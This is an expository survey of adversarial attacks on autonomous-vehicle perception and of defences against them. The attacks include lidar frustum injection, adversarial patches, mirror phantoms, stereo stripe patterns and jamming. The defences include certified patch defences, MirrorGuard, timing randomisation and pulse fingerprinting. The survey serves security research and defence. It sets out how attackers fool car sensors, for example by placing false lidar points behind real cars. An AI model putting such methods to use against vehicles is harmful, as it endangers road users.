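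Research pipelines often leave out features that would stop an error in a real system. In one physical experiment, researchers placed objects around a parked car to disturb lidar detections of it. The small position errors caused a model to predict that the parked car would move, which could make another car brake hard to give way. According to Zhang and colleagues, Baidu's Apollo software would not have made that mistake, because it doesn't predict a path for a stationary object. Apollo also smooths objects' recorded movements before predicting where they will go. Earlier attacks targeted a neural network that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings.

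Whether an attack makes a car fail also depends on the car's physical properties. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues cite a study in which many successful attacks on a model did not make the vehicle fail, mainly because the attacks' designers had ignored properties such as how fast the vehicle can brake or turn and where its sensors are mounted.

Failing to detect a pedestrian in the car's path is dangerous almost anywhere, but other errors matter only in particular traffic scenes. A misread speed limit may change little if the car is already in slow traffic, and a late detection matters most when two vehicles are approaching each other quickly. Attacks on prediction may require another vehicle to be where a lane change would cut off the victim. An attacker has to create such a scene or wait for one, and a success rate measured only in suitable scenes does not account for that difficulty.

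Downstream software can also make a small error worse. Zhang and colleagues tried three untested ideas on a recorded drive from nuScenes:

- **Changing labels:** They changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle". The tracker treated it as a new object and, after half a second, dropped the original car along with the record of its movement. The new track was too short for the prediction module to use, so the software no longer predicted where the real car would go.
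- **Late lidar data:** They delayed the lidar by one second, and the fused detector missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. At 60 kilometres per hour, a lidar scan that is one second old shows the surroundings from 17 metres farther back.
- **Wrong position:** They moved the car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre. Every other road user then appeared displaced, and the software wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

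The team inserted all three errors directly into the data, without attacking a sensor, and no car acted on the results. The experiments therefore show that the software can amplify such errors, but they don't show that an attacker could produce them on the road. The first experiment's result also depends on the tracker, because one that allowed an object's label to change would have kept the car's history.

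### What fusion stops

Zhang and colleagues examined 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only four of which had been tested against sensor fusion. The other 55 may not work on a car that combines sensors.

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how much protection camera-lidar fusion gives. They first simulated the older kind of lidar attack, which injects a ghost car without regard to the camera image. Three of four fusion algorithms usually accepted the ghost less than 5% of the time. The fourth, EPNET, accepted it much more often, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack, so its failure may come from accepting weak evidence too readily.

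The protection depends on how the software combines the sensors. If it requires both sensors to support an object, it rejects a ghost that appears in only one. If it accepts an object that either sensor reports, so as not to miss a pedestrian, the same ghost gets through. But an attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian has to erase her from only one sensor under the first rule and from both under the second. No simple rule of this kind protects against both errors, so a fused system has to weigh the sensors according to the situation, and an attacker can try to exploit that weighting.

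### Frustum attacks

A ghost is more convincing if the camera detects a real object in the same direction. A single camera records a point at position (X, Y, Z) at the same place in the image as a point at (kX, kY, kZ), where k is any positive number. The box that a camera detector draws around a car therefore covers a pyramid-shaped region of space, called a frustum, that widens with distance. In a frustum attack, the attacker injects lidar points inside this region, in front of or behind the real car. The camera still detects a car in that direction, so the two sensors appear to agree.

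A simple overlap test may not help. Suppose the real car is 25 metres away and the lidar reports one of the same size at 32 metres. Projected onto the image, the false car is 25/32, or 78%, as wide and as high as the real one. If its box lies inside the real car's box, the two overlap by 0.78², or 61%, enough to pass a 50% threshold. A false car at 50 metres would overlap by only 25% and fail. Some fusion designs skip this comparison and instead use the camera's box to select a region of the point cloud, then look for one object inside it.

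Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million attacks on seven algorithms, using recorded scenes from KITTI. In one example, a real car 25 metres away returned 238 lidar points. The team added 20 false points about 7 metres behind it, and the algorithm reported the car at the false position. This error both removes the real car and creates a false one, because the algorithm allows only one object in each frustum.

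When the real car was 15 to 40 metres away, an appearing attack could succeed against nearly every car in the data for every algorithm the team tested. At 35 metres, the attack could also hide half of the cars from every algorithm except EPNET. However, the team counted a car as vulnerable if any tested combination of point count and distance worked. An attacker on the road can't try them all, so a single attempt is less likely to succeed than these figures suggest.

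A random cluster of false points worked about as well as the outline of a car, so the attack tolerates some imprecision. It also evaded several detectors built to catch lidar attacks. But the points still had to form a compact cluster. Timing randomisation, which the study didn't test, would scatter them in distance.

The team then passed the false detections to a tracker based on a Kalman filter. Either the detector or the tracker could reject a ghost, and the tracker did so when a measurement was too far from the predicted position. In a scene at a junction, the attacker injected ten clusters over two seconds, placed so that a car 35 metres away seemed to be accelerating towards the victim. The tracker accepted eight of them and predicted a collision in just over a second.

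A second scene involved two cars on a motorway, both travelling at 90 kilometres per hour. Over one second, in which the victim would travel 25 metres, five false detections made the car in front appear to pull away. An adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead, would then accelerate towards a car that had not moved away. This attack also depends on the rule of one object per frustum. Software that kept both the real and false detections might continue to follow the real car.

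Hallyburton and colleagues also tested Apollo, which made an emergency stop for a false object in front of a real car. The team recorded a simulated drive, added the attack to the recording, ran Apollo on the altered data and replayed its commands in the simulator, so the test was not fully closed-loop. The replay was valid up to the emergency stop because Apollo's commands in the two runs matched until then.

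The physical evidence is narrower. The researchers injected false points into the output of an old VLP-16 lidar, placing them behind a real car and moving them nearer and farther away. The lidar and the attacker's equipment stayed still. Later work, including the test at 60 kilometres per hour described earlier, has shown that an attacker can keep a laser on a moving lidar, but that test was not a frustum attack on a fused system.

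Radar could expose the ghost because it would measure the real car's distance and speed independently, but none of the fusion algorithms in the study used radar. A stereo camera would give a second estimate of distance, although striped patterns can falsify that estimate too.

### Misleading a fused detector through its camera

Frustum attacks falsify only the lidar data. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked the camera input of six fusion models with adversarial patches and left the lidar data intact. Lidar provides most of the information about an object's position in three dimensions, but the models combine features from both sensors inside one network, so false features from the camera can spread into the combined result.

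The team first mapped which parts of an image each model was sensitive to. A program searched for a pattern that lowered the detection scores while altering as little of the image as possible, so the areas it still altered were the most vulnerable. Four models were sensitive mainly where the image showed vehicles or people, and the other two almost everywhere, including the road.

A patch on the target object worked against all six fusion models. The target's average score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, while the detection of other objects hardly changed. A camera-only model's score fell by 90%, compared with an average of 79% for the fusion models. The lidar data therefore gave some protection, but not much against an attacker with white-box knowledge.

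By contrast, patches on the road or elsewhere in the background greatly reduced the accuracy of the two models that were sensitive everywhere but had almost no effect on the other four. On a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the two sensitive models fell from 0.824 to 0.353 and from 0.886 to 0.553. Such a patch can hide people who were not in the scene when the attacker designed it. Depending on the fusion network, an attacker may therefore have to reach the target object or only the road near it.

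These results are for detectors, and a lower score does not always fall below the detection threshold. The physical test was also partly artificial. Cheng and colleagues photographed people crossing a road, with and without a printed patch, and substituted the photographs for camera images in 30 recorded frames. They arranged the people to match the lidar data from the original drive, but no lidar had scanned the people or the patch. The patch lowered the average pedestrian score from 0.672 to 0.217.

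### Attacking both sensors at once

An attacker who can mislead the camera and the lidar together doesn't have to exploit a weakness in how the software combines their data. The specially shaped objects described earlier mislead both sensors by altering the scene. Khan and colleagues proposed using an infrared pattern to imitate a pedestrian in the camera image and injected false points to imitate one at the same position in the lidar data.

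They tested the idea only in software, pasting pictures of pedestrians into recorded camera images and adding artificial points to the matching lidar scans. In their published example, the detector reported the false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene.

This is weak evidence about fusion, because Khan and colleagues describe the detector, PointPillars, as a fusion model, while Hallyburton and colleagues classify it as using lidar alone. If the test used the standard version, the false points could have produced the pedestrian without the picture. It would have been useful to attack each sensor separately and then both together, but the published result covers only the combined attack.

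The simulation also assumes that an attacker can produce both signals. A pasted picture of a pedestrian is much sharper than an infrared pattern that has passed through air and a camera's infrared filter, and the lidar points appeared exactly where the researchers put them. Khan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and claim only that the software would be vulnerable if someone could create such readings.

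Coordinated attacks remain rare in research. Khan and colleagues found that seven of the 48 studies they reviewed attacked a fused system, and some of those falsified only one sensor. They attribute this partly to the resources needed to synchronise several attacks and partly to a common assumption that adding sensors is enough to make a car secure. Sixteen of the 48 studies recommended fusion as a defence, often without testing it against the attack they had demonstrated.

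### When one network does the driving

Zhang and colleagues leave end-to-end driving out of their graph. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define it as using a single model to turn sensor inputs directly into control actions, and list OpenPilot as an example. In other designs, the network produces a path for a separate controller to follow. Either way, the software may have no separate list of objects, no tracker that waits for several detections and no module that predicts each road user's path.

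To make a modular car brake, an attacker has to create an object that the detector recognises and the tracker accepts. In an end-to-end car, the attacker can search directly for a pattern that changes the car's path, even if the pattern resembles no object. The patches in *Off the Rails* worked this way.

It is also harder to predict how long an attack has to last. A tracker may have a fixed rule, such as requiring three detections before it confirms an object. A network that receives several frames might learn to ignore brief errors, or one striking frame might influence its decisions for some time, so researchers have to measure this for each network. An end-to-end design can also make a failure harder to diagnose, because engineers can't look up whether the car failed to detect the pedestrian or detected her and chose the wrong path. Some systems, including Waymo's, avoid this problem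 by having the network report objects as well.

A car driven by an end-to-end network still can't change course instantly. A limit on how fast the steering can change, like the one in the lane-centring attack, would also restrain the network if applied to its output. An attacker who wants the car to leave its lane or hit something therefore generally has to mislead it for many frames in a row.

### Attacks outside research

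The surveys by Zhang's and Khan's teams describe no deliberate attack, direct or indirect, on a vehicle in public service. Researchers carried out the tests on commercial cars described in earlier sections. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but this figure includes crashes from any cause, and they attribute none to an attack.

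That is only weak evidence that no attack has happened, because both surveys cover research papers, not police or company records. Also, if a robotaxi braked for a false lidar return, its operator might record it as an ordinary false alarm and not investigate further.

Vandalism, such as smashing a lidar or spraying paint over a camera, is a separate matter because it disables the sensor without making the car perceive anything in particular. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This exploited the cars' caution, but the cones were real obstructions, so it was closer to blocking a car than to deceiving it.

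A car can also misperceive an ordinary scene, such as a striped fence, without any attack. It would respond just as it would if an attacker's pattern had caused the same false detection.

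## Defences against an altered scene

Pulse fingerprinting can't detect a roadside mirror, because the mirror reflects the lidar's own pulses. Software that looks for traces of injected signals has the same problem. Bouferroum and colleagues ran two such checks, CARLO and ADoPT, on real recordings of a mirror attack, and both missed all 191 phantoms. Likewise, verifying that a camera image is genuine would not reveal an attack that uses a sticker on a stop sign, because the sticker was really there.

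A defence against an altered scene therefore has to work after the sensor has taken its measurement. Engineers can make the model harder to mislead, check whether a detected object is physically plausible, or compare the scene with a stored map. Most published defences concern the model and come from general research on image recognition. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) reviewed 237 papers, of which 115 dealt mainly with defences. Only 33 of those were specifically about autonomous systems.

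### Training on attacked examples

In adversarial training, developers attack their own network while they train it. The training program looks for the network values θ that achieve

min over θ of E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label, and δ is the change an attacker makes to the image. S is the set of changes the developers want the network to resist, such as any pattern within a small square. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the training images.

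The program first solves the inner problem by searching for the change that raises the loss most, much as an attacker computes a patch. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss on the altered image, and repeats the process with the next images. If each search takes ten steps, training needs about eleven times as much computation as usual.

The method also slightly lowers the network's accuracy on unaltered scenes. It makes the network rely less on textures that an attacker can print, but those textures also help it recognise real objects.

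More seriously, the network learns to resist only the changes in S. Training on small square patches may do little against a poster that resembles street art or an oddly shaped object on a car's roof. Even within one type of attack, an adaptive attacker can compute a new pattern against the retrained network. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested this with scratches on a camera's cover, which make a network misjudge distances. The researchers trained the network on scratched images, then optimised the scratches again, and these still shifted its depth estimates. Scratching the cover alters the camera rather than the scene, but a patch designer can recompute a pattern in the same way.

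Curran and colleagues describe a cycle in which each new defence leads to an attack that gets round it. They say this happens mainly because it is hard to prove that a defence is secure. However, such proofs do exist for patches of limited size.

### Masking the patch twice

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the output. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents one that works with any image classifier. It covers parts of the image with blank masks, because a patch can't influence the classifier if a mask hides it completely.

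The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the masks have to cover every possible position. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide to leave no gaps. Suppose the image is 224 pixels square and the patch is at most 32 pixels square, or about 2% of the image's area. With six mask positions in each direction, s is 33, so the defender needs 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide.

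Suppose the image shows a stop sign with a patch that makes the classifier label it a speed limit sign. In the first round, the program applies each of the 36 masks to the image separately and classifies each result. If all the labels agreed, the program would accept that label. Here, the classifier answers "stop" when the mask covers the patch and "speed limit" for most of the other masks.

The majority may be wrong, so the program tests each dissenting label in a second round. It keeps the mask that produced "stop" and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. The first mask already hides the patch, so the label stays "stop" every time and the program returns it. If another mask covered only half the patch and produced "give way", one of the second masks hides the whole patch and the label changes to "stop", so the program rejects "give way". If no dissenting label passes, the program returns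 the majority label.

The guarantee has two conditions. At least one mask must cover the whole patch, and the classifier must label the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. If both hold, all three outcomes are safe:

- **All first-round labels agree:** One of them comes from an image without the patch and is correct, so they all are.
- **A dissenting label passes the second round:** One of the second masks hid the patch and gave the correct label. Since all the second-round labels agree, the label that passed is correct.
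- **No dissenting label passes:** The majority must be correct. Otherwise the correct label would have been among the dissenters and would have passed.

The proof doesn't depend on what the patch shows, so it holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of test images against any square patch covering 2% of the image. Accuracy on images without a patch was 83.9%.

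The 62.1% figure was measured on a test set whose correct labels are known, so a car can't use it to determine whether the image in front of it is one of the protected ones. The guarantee also covers only small patches. On a stop sign 75 centimetres wide that fills the image, a 2% patch is about 11 centimetres wide. The guarantee would not cover a larger sticker, or two separate ones, unless the defender had planned for it with larger or additional masks.

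Computation is another obstacle. PatchCleanser usually needs 36 classifications for a clean image, but can need up to 1,296 for an attacked one. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced its two rounds of masking with a single round of overlapping masks, so the number of classifications grows in proportion to the number of masks rather than its square. They report certifying 75.5% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

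The single-round voting rule may be weaker than those figures suggest. Exactly k masks cover each possible patch. If the labels disagree, the program returns a label that appears exactly k times, or the majority label if there is none. An attacker might design a patch that lets one mask beyond these k produce the correct label. The correct label would then appear k + 1 times, and the program could return a wrong majority label. PatchCleanser's second round prevents this attack.

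### Certificates for images from the road

A car receives images with no indication of whether they already contain a patch. It could still apply PatchCleanser's test, which would require every masked version to have the same label as the unmasked image. But an image whose patch had fooled the classifier would always fail the test and get no certificate, because the mask that hides the patch restores the original label.

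*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses separate tests for images that appear clean and images that appear to contain a patch. It applies up to four masks at once to recover the original label and check that no further patch could have changed it. On ImageNet images with a patch 16 pixels wide, its certified accuracy was 35.1%. *PatchCURE* (2023), an earlier defence designed to reduce the computation needed for certification, certified none of them. A car's planner could use such a certificate to decide whether to rely on a sign's label or slow down, although about two thirds of patched images would have no certificate.

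Some defences only warn of a patch, without trying to recover the correct label. An attacker can trigger constant warnings, which is a problem for a car with no driver to take over. Earlier methods also couldn't certify images that the classifier already mislabelled or that received different labels under different masks. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified warnings to many of these images.

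### From one label to many objects

All these guarantees are for classifiers, which give the whole image one label. A street scene contains many objects, and a car has to locate each one. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to images with several labels. It can protect the labels "pedestrian" and "bus", but not the positions of those objects in the image.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) extended certification to object detection. Its program draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it hides one side of the image and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps the sides. If a pedestrian has a patch on her coat, hiding everything above a line just below the patch can leave her legs visible, and the detector may recognise a person from the legs alone. The program then adds any objects that were missed in the full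 image and merges duplicates.

If an object is certified, a box with the correct label covers at least a set fraction of it, whatever the patch shows. The program can run without knowing the patch's size, but the certificate specifies a size and a set of possible positions. An earlier method, DetectorGuard, could certify only about 30% of objects in one standard collection of photographs and 10% in another, even when the patch was small and far from the object. Xiang and colleagues certified roughly two to six times as many, and normal performance fell by about one percentage point.

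A box around part of a pedestrian may be enough to make the car brake, but it can give the wrong distance. If the software estimates distance from the height of the box, and the box covers only half of her height, she appears twice as far away. The method is also slow, because with ten lines in each direction, the detector would have to run 41 times per frame.

ObjectSeeker protects only against attacks that hide objects. It adds objects the detector missed but keeps everything the detector found in the full image, including false objects. It therefore doesn't stop attacks that make a car detect a traffic sign that isn't there. These are easier than hiding a real sign, because one false detection can put a sign in the car's memory.

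Progress on detectors since then has been limited. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) notes that certified defences still need strict assumptions, including limits on the size and number of patches. Many other defences try to find and remove the patch, but they lack a proof, so an adaptive attacker may design a patch they miss. *IPG* (2025), which generates varied patches for adversarial training, describes a comprehensive defence as still out of reach.

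### Testing whether a figure is real

Adversarial training and masking would not stop a car from detecting a pedestrian projected onto a wall, because its object detector correctly recognises a picture of a pedestrian. The car needs to determine that it is only a picture. Nassi and colleagues, who showed projected phantoms to commercial cars, built a camera-only system to identify them. It uses four small neural networks to assess an object's surroundings, surface, light and depth, and combines their results. It identified 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real objects.

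The clues come from ordinary geometry and optics. A plausible size is one of them. If an object stands on a flat road, its height is

camera height × (object's height in rows ÷ rows between its feet and the horizon).

For a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a figure 113 pixel rows tall in the image with its feet 100 rows below the horizon is 1.7 metres tall. A projected figure 200 rows tall with its feet 50 rows below the horizon would have to be 6 metres tall.

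As a car moves forward, nearer objects grow faster in its camera image, which reveals their depth. Suppose a pedestrian is 30 metres away and a wall is 10 metres behind her. When the car has moved 5 metres closer, she appears 20% larger and the wall about 14% larger. A figure projected onto the wall also grows by only about 14%, like the bricks around it.

Brightness is another clue that a figure is projected, because a projector can only add light. A projected coat can't be darker than the surface behind it, whereas a real dark coat often is. The texture of bricks or leaves may also show through the projected figure.

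An attacker can avoid leaving some of these clues. A cardboard cut-out, for example, has a plausible size, reflects light naturally and stands apart from the wall. Depth estimates can also be wrong. In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 3,000 scenes with flat pictures that appear three-dimensional, which misled depth software that used one camera, two cameras or several views. They improved the estimates by using a vision-language model to judge which depth was more plausible, but text in the scene can mislead such a model.

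Rejecting a real pedestrian is far more dangerous than braking for a phantom, so these tests need an extremely low false-alarm rate. Even if a test rejected none of 1,000 real objects, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

### Removing a mirror's reflections

A lidar phantom created by a mirror passes most of these tests, because it has the depth and size of the real object it copies. MirrorGuard, which Bouferroum and colleagues presented in November 2026, instead looks for evidence that the laser beam reached the object by way of a mirror. Three consequences of the reflection help:

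- **Direction:** Every phantom point lies in a direction that passes through the mirror's outline.
- **Opacity:** The lidar can't see through the mirror, so a point that appears to be behind it can't come from a direct path.
- **Brightness:** The double reflection makes the phantom dimmer than the original object.

The program looks for flat, nearly vertical surfaces that could be mirrors. It then finds groups of points that appear to lie behind them and checks whether each group is unusually dark for its distance and persists over several scans. It removes the groups that meet both conditions before the detector receives the point cloud. This also keeps the phantom object out of the map of occupied space, where it could stop the car even if the detector didn't recognise it.

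The team tested MirrorGuard on nine recordings of real mirror attacks, with three mirror angles and three mirror sizes. It removed 96.3% of the phantoms' points, and 98.3% of the points it removed belonged to phantoms. It wrongly removed 483 of 22.9 million other points. After this filtering, one detector still found 3,275 of the 3,296 real objects it had found before. In two recorded city drives without an attack, MirrorGuard removed no points from objects in the car's path.

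On an ordinary processor, the filter took 59 milliseconds per scan on average and finished within the lidar's 100-millisecond scan period 98.9% of the time. It needs several scans to confirm a phantom, so it holds back points in suspicious directions, about 5% of a scan. These points reach the driving software after 0.73 seconds instead of 0.13. The software could therefore be late to detect a real pedestrian who steps in front of a suspected mirror. At 30 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 6 metres in 0.73 seconds.

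The researchers also considered an adaptive attacker who knows every setting and makes the phantom brighter, which they simulated by raising the brightness of the phantom's points. The table compares the results with those at the original brightness. For the last row, they switched off the brightness test, and the phantom in the driving simulation was about 3.6 times as bright as the original.

| Condition | Phantom points removed, real recordings | Phantom points removed, simulated scans | False stops in simulated driving |
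|---|---|---|---|
| Original brightness | 96.3% | 98.7% | 0 of 20 drives |
| About twice as bright | 89.3% | 81.6% | 0 of 10 drives |
| Brightness test switched off | 89.2% | 79.6% | 0 of 10 drives |

MirrorGuard can therefore prevent a false stop even when it leaves some phantom points in place. In five more drives with another car behind, it also prevented the rear-end crash that happened every time without it.

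An attacker could also try to make MirrorGuard erase a real object by placing the phantom beside it. In simulation, this removed at most 7.2% of a pedestrian's points. The adult with 80 points described in the first section would lose about six, probably too few to hide her.

Of five detectors trained on labelled recordings, LMNet removed the most phantom points, eliminating 98.4% when its training data included the mirror angle used in the test. For the two outermost angles, the rate fell to 50% when the training data left out the tested angle. As with adversarial training, the learned defence worked much better against attacks that resembled its examples. A defence based on physics is useful here because it doesn't need such examples. MirrorGuard removed 96.6% of phantom points in the same recordings without any training.

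MirrorGuard covers only flat, stationary mirrors that make a phantom object appear, so it wouldn't stop an attack that uses a mirror to hide a traffic cone. Its main tests also need at least four scans. At 35 kilometres per hour, it missed the phantom in two simulated drives where it appeared in only three scans, although the tracker barely registered the phantom either. The real recordings all come from one lidar at one site, and the team hasn't specifically tested MirrorGuard near glass buildings, on wet roads, or in rain or fog.

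### Detecting ambiguous stereo matches

Stripes mislead a stereo camera by giving its software several plausible matches for the same point. In 2025, *DepthVanish* described stereo depth estimation as lacking effective defences. In 2026, Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that leading defences were ineffective against their repeated patterns. They proposed using similarity scores, which measure how well parts of the two images match, to detect and suppress false depths while the camera is running.

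Checking the score makes sense because the software has to compute something like it anyway. With stripes, the best score looks convincing on its own, but other shifts score almost as well, which shows that the distance is uncertain.

A check that rejects a false distance doesn't supply the true one. If the software then deletes the uncertain area, an attack meant to change a vehicle's apparent distance could hide the vehicle instead. The planner should therefore treat the area as unknown rather than empty, or get the distance from another source. Fences and railings can produce the same ambiguity, so the check will also reject some patterns that aren't attacks. Those rejections may still be correct, because the measured distance may be wrong there too.

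An adaptive attacker would try to make the false match clearly better than the true one, for example by varying the stripes slightly. But the attack relies on the stripes repeating, and changes that stop the two matches from scoring almost equally may also make the false distance harder to control. A second camera is not enough to ensure correct depth. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, scratches over one camera of a stereo pair corrupted the combined depth even though the other camera had a clean view.

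### What a stored map can confirm

A detailed map gives the car information that a roadside attacker can't change with a sticker. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop even if its camera misses the sign. If the camera detects a sign that isn't on the map, the car can check the sign more closely before accepting it.

A stored map of road signs protects better against hidden signs than against false ones. Stopping for a mapped sign that someone has removed usually does little harm, but ignoring a real new stop sign could cause a crash. To be safe, a car therefore has to stop when either the map or the camera shows a stop sign, so an attacker can still make it stop by putting up a false one. For traffic lights, the map gives the position but not the current colour.

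Maps can also expose false lane markings. In the dirty-road attack, the false estimate of the lane would have disagreed with the map. A car that knew its position to within 20 centimetres could notice the difference before it drifted out of a highway lane. This defence depends on an accurate position, which an attacker may be able to falsify through the lidar. The map also doesn't help with pedestrians and other vehicles, because it doesn't contain them.

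Checking the camera against a stored map gives much less protection at roadworks. Crews move lanes, cover old signs and put up temporary ones, so the camera may be right and the map wrong. A car that trusted the map could drive into a closed lane, but if it always trusted new markings, it would also follow an attacker's. Cones, barriers and workers help show that roadworks are real, but an attacker can put out cones too.

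An operator can wait until several cars report the same change before updating the map. This filters out random errors, but the reports aren't independent if all the cars use the same detector. A poster that fools one car may fool every car that passes it, and the false sign could be added to the map. Confirmation from the road authority or a human reviewer would be more reliable, but until it arrives, the car has to decide from what its sensors show.

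## Defences against injected signals

A laser pulse fired from the roadside can differ from an echo of the lidar's own pulse. It may come from the wrong direction, have a slightly different wavelength, arrive at an unexpected time or lack a code that the lidar put into its outgoing pulses. A sensor that checks for these differences can reject the false pulse before it becomes a point in the point cloud.

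Lidar and radar have an advantage over cameras because they transmit their own signals. If the sensor varies part of its signal at random, an attacker has to guess that part or react after the signal has left the car. A camera transmits nothing, so it can only restrict which light it accepts and when.

### Filters, hoods and shielding

An optical filter lets through only certain wavelengths. On a camera, it can block the near-infrared light that made a Tesla display a false red light. On a lidar, it mainly blocks sunlight and lets an attacker's laser through, because that laser normally has the same wavelength as the lidar's.

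The lidar's filter can't be very narrow either, because a laser's wavelength changes with temperature. In their 2025 study of attacks on moving cars, Sato and colleagues cite a laser diode whose wavelength shifts by 3 nanometres for every 10 degrees. A lidar that used such a diode between −20 and 60 degrees without temperature control would need a filter at least 24 nanometres wide.

An unusual wavelength can help protect a lidar for a while, as it did for the Ouster lidar in Sato and colleagues' 2024 study, where the attack affected only 28 points. But an Intel lidar with a wavelength only 5 nanometres shorter lost 91% of the points in the area the attack reached.

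A hood or a narrower receiver limits the directions from which a sensor accepts light. A scanning lidar needs to accept light only from where it has just fired, so in principle an attacker could affect only a thin slice of the scan. However, a single laser altered points across more than 80 degrees on the VLP-16, so strong light must have entered its receiver from well outside that direction. A hood can't protect a forward-facing camera from a laser in front of the car, because the camera has to look that way.

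Metal shielding weakens electromagnetic interference before it reaches the wiring. *Ghost Talk*, a study of heart implants and devices with microphones, proposed simple shielding and a check for contaminated signals. Interference affected the implants from 1 to 2 metres away in air, but only from about 5 centimetres in salt water, which imitates the body. The study did not cover car sensors, whose housings need a window for light. In the *PhantomLiDAR* experiments, interference removed points from all five commercial lidars, so their housings did not block enough of it. Shielding also can't protect a radar from false echoes in its own frequency band, because its antenna has to receive that band.

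### Unpredictable timing

If a lidar randomises when it fires, pulses that an attacker sends in advance appear at the wrong distances. The lidar's own echoes are unaffected because it measures them from the actual firing time. Nagata and colleagues recommend this defence against false walls that mislead a car about its own position.

Five of the nine lidars in the 2024 study had this feature: the Ouster OS1-32, Livox Horizon, Robosense Helios, Intel L515 and Leddar Pixell. Manufacturers introduced it to stop nearby lidars from interfering with each other. Sato and colleagues found that it adds no risk to eyes, causes little delay and does not reduce range. They strongly recommend it for future lidars and advise manufacturers to vary the timing as much as possible.

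Their results support the first recommendation better than the second. The Helios's timing variation typically moves false points by 1.5 metres, which cut a phantom car's success rate against one detector from 100% to 2%. With the Pixell's much larger variation of 110 metres, the phantom succeeded 60% of the time. A second detector showed the opposite trend, with success falling from 54% to 21%. Any overlapping detection counted as a success, so widely scattered points may sometimes have triggered an overlapping false box by chance.

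Timing randomisation is much less effective against hiding attacks. It works mainly against those that have to predict the next pulse, although Sato and colleagues rate it as highly effective against hiding attacks in general. In their driving simulation, the unsynchronised attack caused crashes about as often with the Helios as with the VLP-16, which has no randomisation.

A relay also gets around the randomisation, because it reacts to each pulse instead of predicting it.

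### Marking each pulse

Some lidars use pulse fingerprinting. The ones researchers have measured send two pulses for each distance measurement, vary the gap between them, and accept a return only if it contains two pulses with the right gap. According to the 2025 study by Sato and colleagues, the Hesai XT32, Hesai AT128 and Livox Mid-360 have fingerprinting. The manufacturers have not published the details. Like timing randomisation, fingerprinting was meant to prevent interference.

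The 2024 study by Sato and colleagues found that fingerprinting is better at stopping attacks that hide real objects than attacks that make false ones appear. They modelled a lidar whose fingerprinting let through about 100 false pulses per scan. The fingerprinting reduced the success of hiding attacks on detectors by 63% on average, but that of appearing attacks by only 3%. A detector can usually still recognise a car that has lost 100 points, but 100 false points can be enough to make it report a car that isn't there. In later tests on commercial lidars, attackers who adapted to fingerprinting made it less effective.

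A longer code would be harder to match by chance, but it would need more pulses. Eye-safety rules limit how much light a lidar can emit in a given time. If it splits a fixed amount of energy among N pulses, each gets 1/N of the energy. The whole beam usually lands on the object, so only the returning light spreads out, and the echo weakens with the square of the distance. The maximum range therefore falls to about

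R/√N,

where R is the range with a single pulse. A lidar that can detect an object at 200 metres with one pulse would reach 141 metres with two and 100 metres with four.

The manufacturer could keep every pulse at full strength, but doubling the number of pulses would then double the laser's average power. Sato and colleagues conclude in their 2025 study that this conflict between code strength, eye safety and range makes simple fingerprints almost unavoidable in current lidars. In an earlier study, they suggest easing the conflict by putting more information into fewer pulses or by using a wavelength of about 1,550 nanometres, which is much safer for eyes.

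Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, take the first approach. Their prototype lidar chip is designed to vary the relative strength of the two pulses as well as the gap between them. It accepts a pair only if

|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ ε.

Here Δt is the gap between the outgoing pulses and r is the ratio of their strengths. Δt′ and r′ are the values measured in the return, and τ and ε are the permitted errors. The ratio stays the same because both pulses take the same path. Pulses sent at a ratio of 5:3 return at 5:3 even if only a millionth of the light comes back. If an attacker's pulses have a one in ten chance of matching the gap and the same chance of matching the ratio, they match both about one time in a hundred.

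The researchers attacked the prototype while it scanned a pedestrian 40 metres away. Every measurement failed without the new check, but 73% gave the right distance with it, enough to make the pedestrian visible again. The team scanned the scene twice with different laser strengths and applied the check to the recorded data afterwards, rather than on the chip itself. The indoor test covered only one kind of attack, and the team acknowledges that a relay would require a separate defence.

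The new code also shortens the lidar's range, because the lidar has to detect the weaker pulse as well. At a ratio of 5:3, the weaker pulse has 60% of the strength of the stronger one and can be detected about 77% as far away. Measuring pulse strength usually takes a lot of power, but the chip cuts the converter's power use by 99% by running the converter only around each peak.

### Recovering a jammed scan

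A lidar under a jamming attack still receives the real echoes. Its processor normally picks the strongest peak in each measurement, which is usually one of the attacker's pulses, and discards the rest of the signal. In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) instead use the full waveform, which records how the received light rises and falls throughout the measurement.

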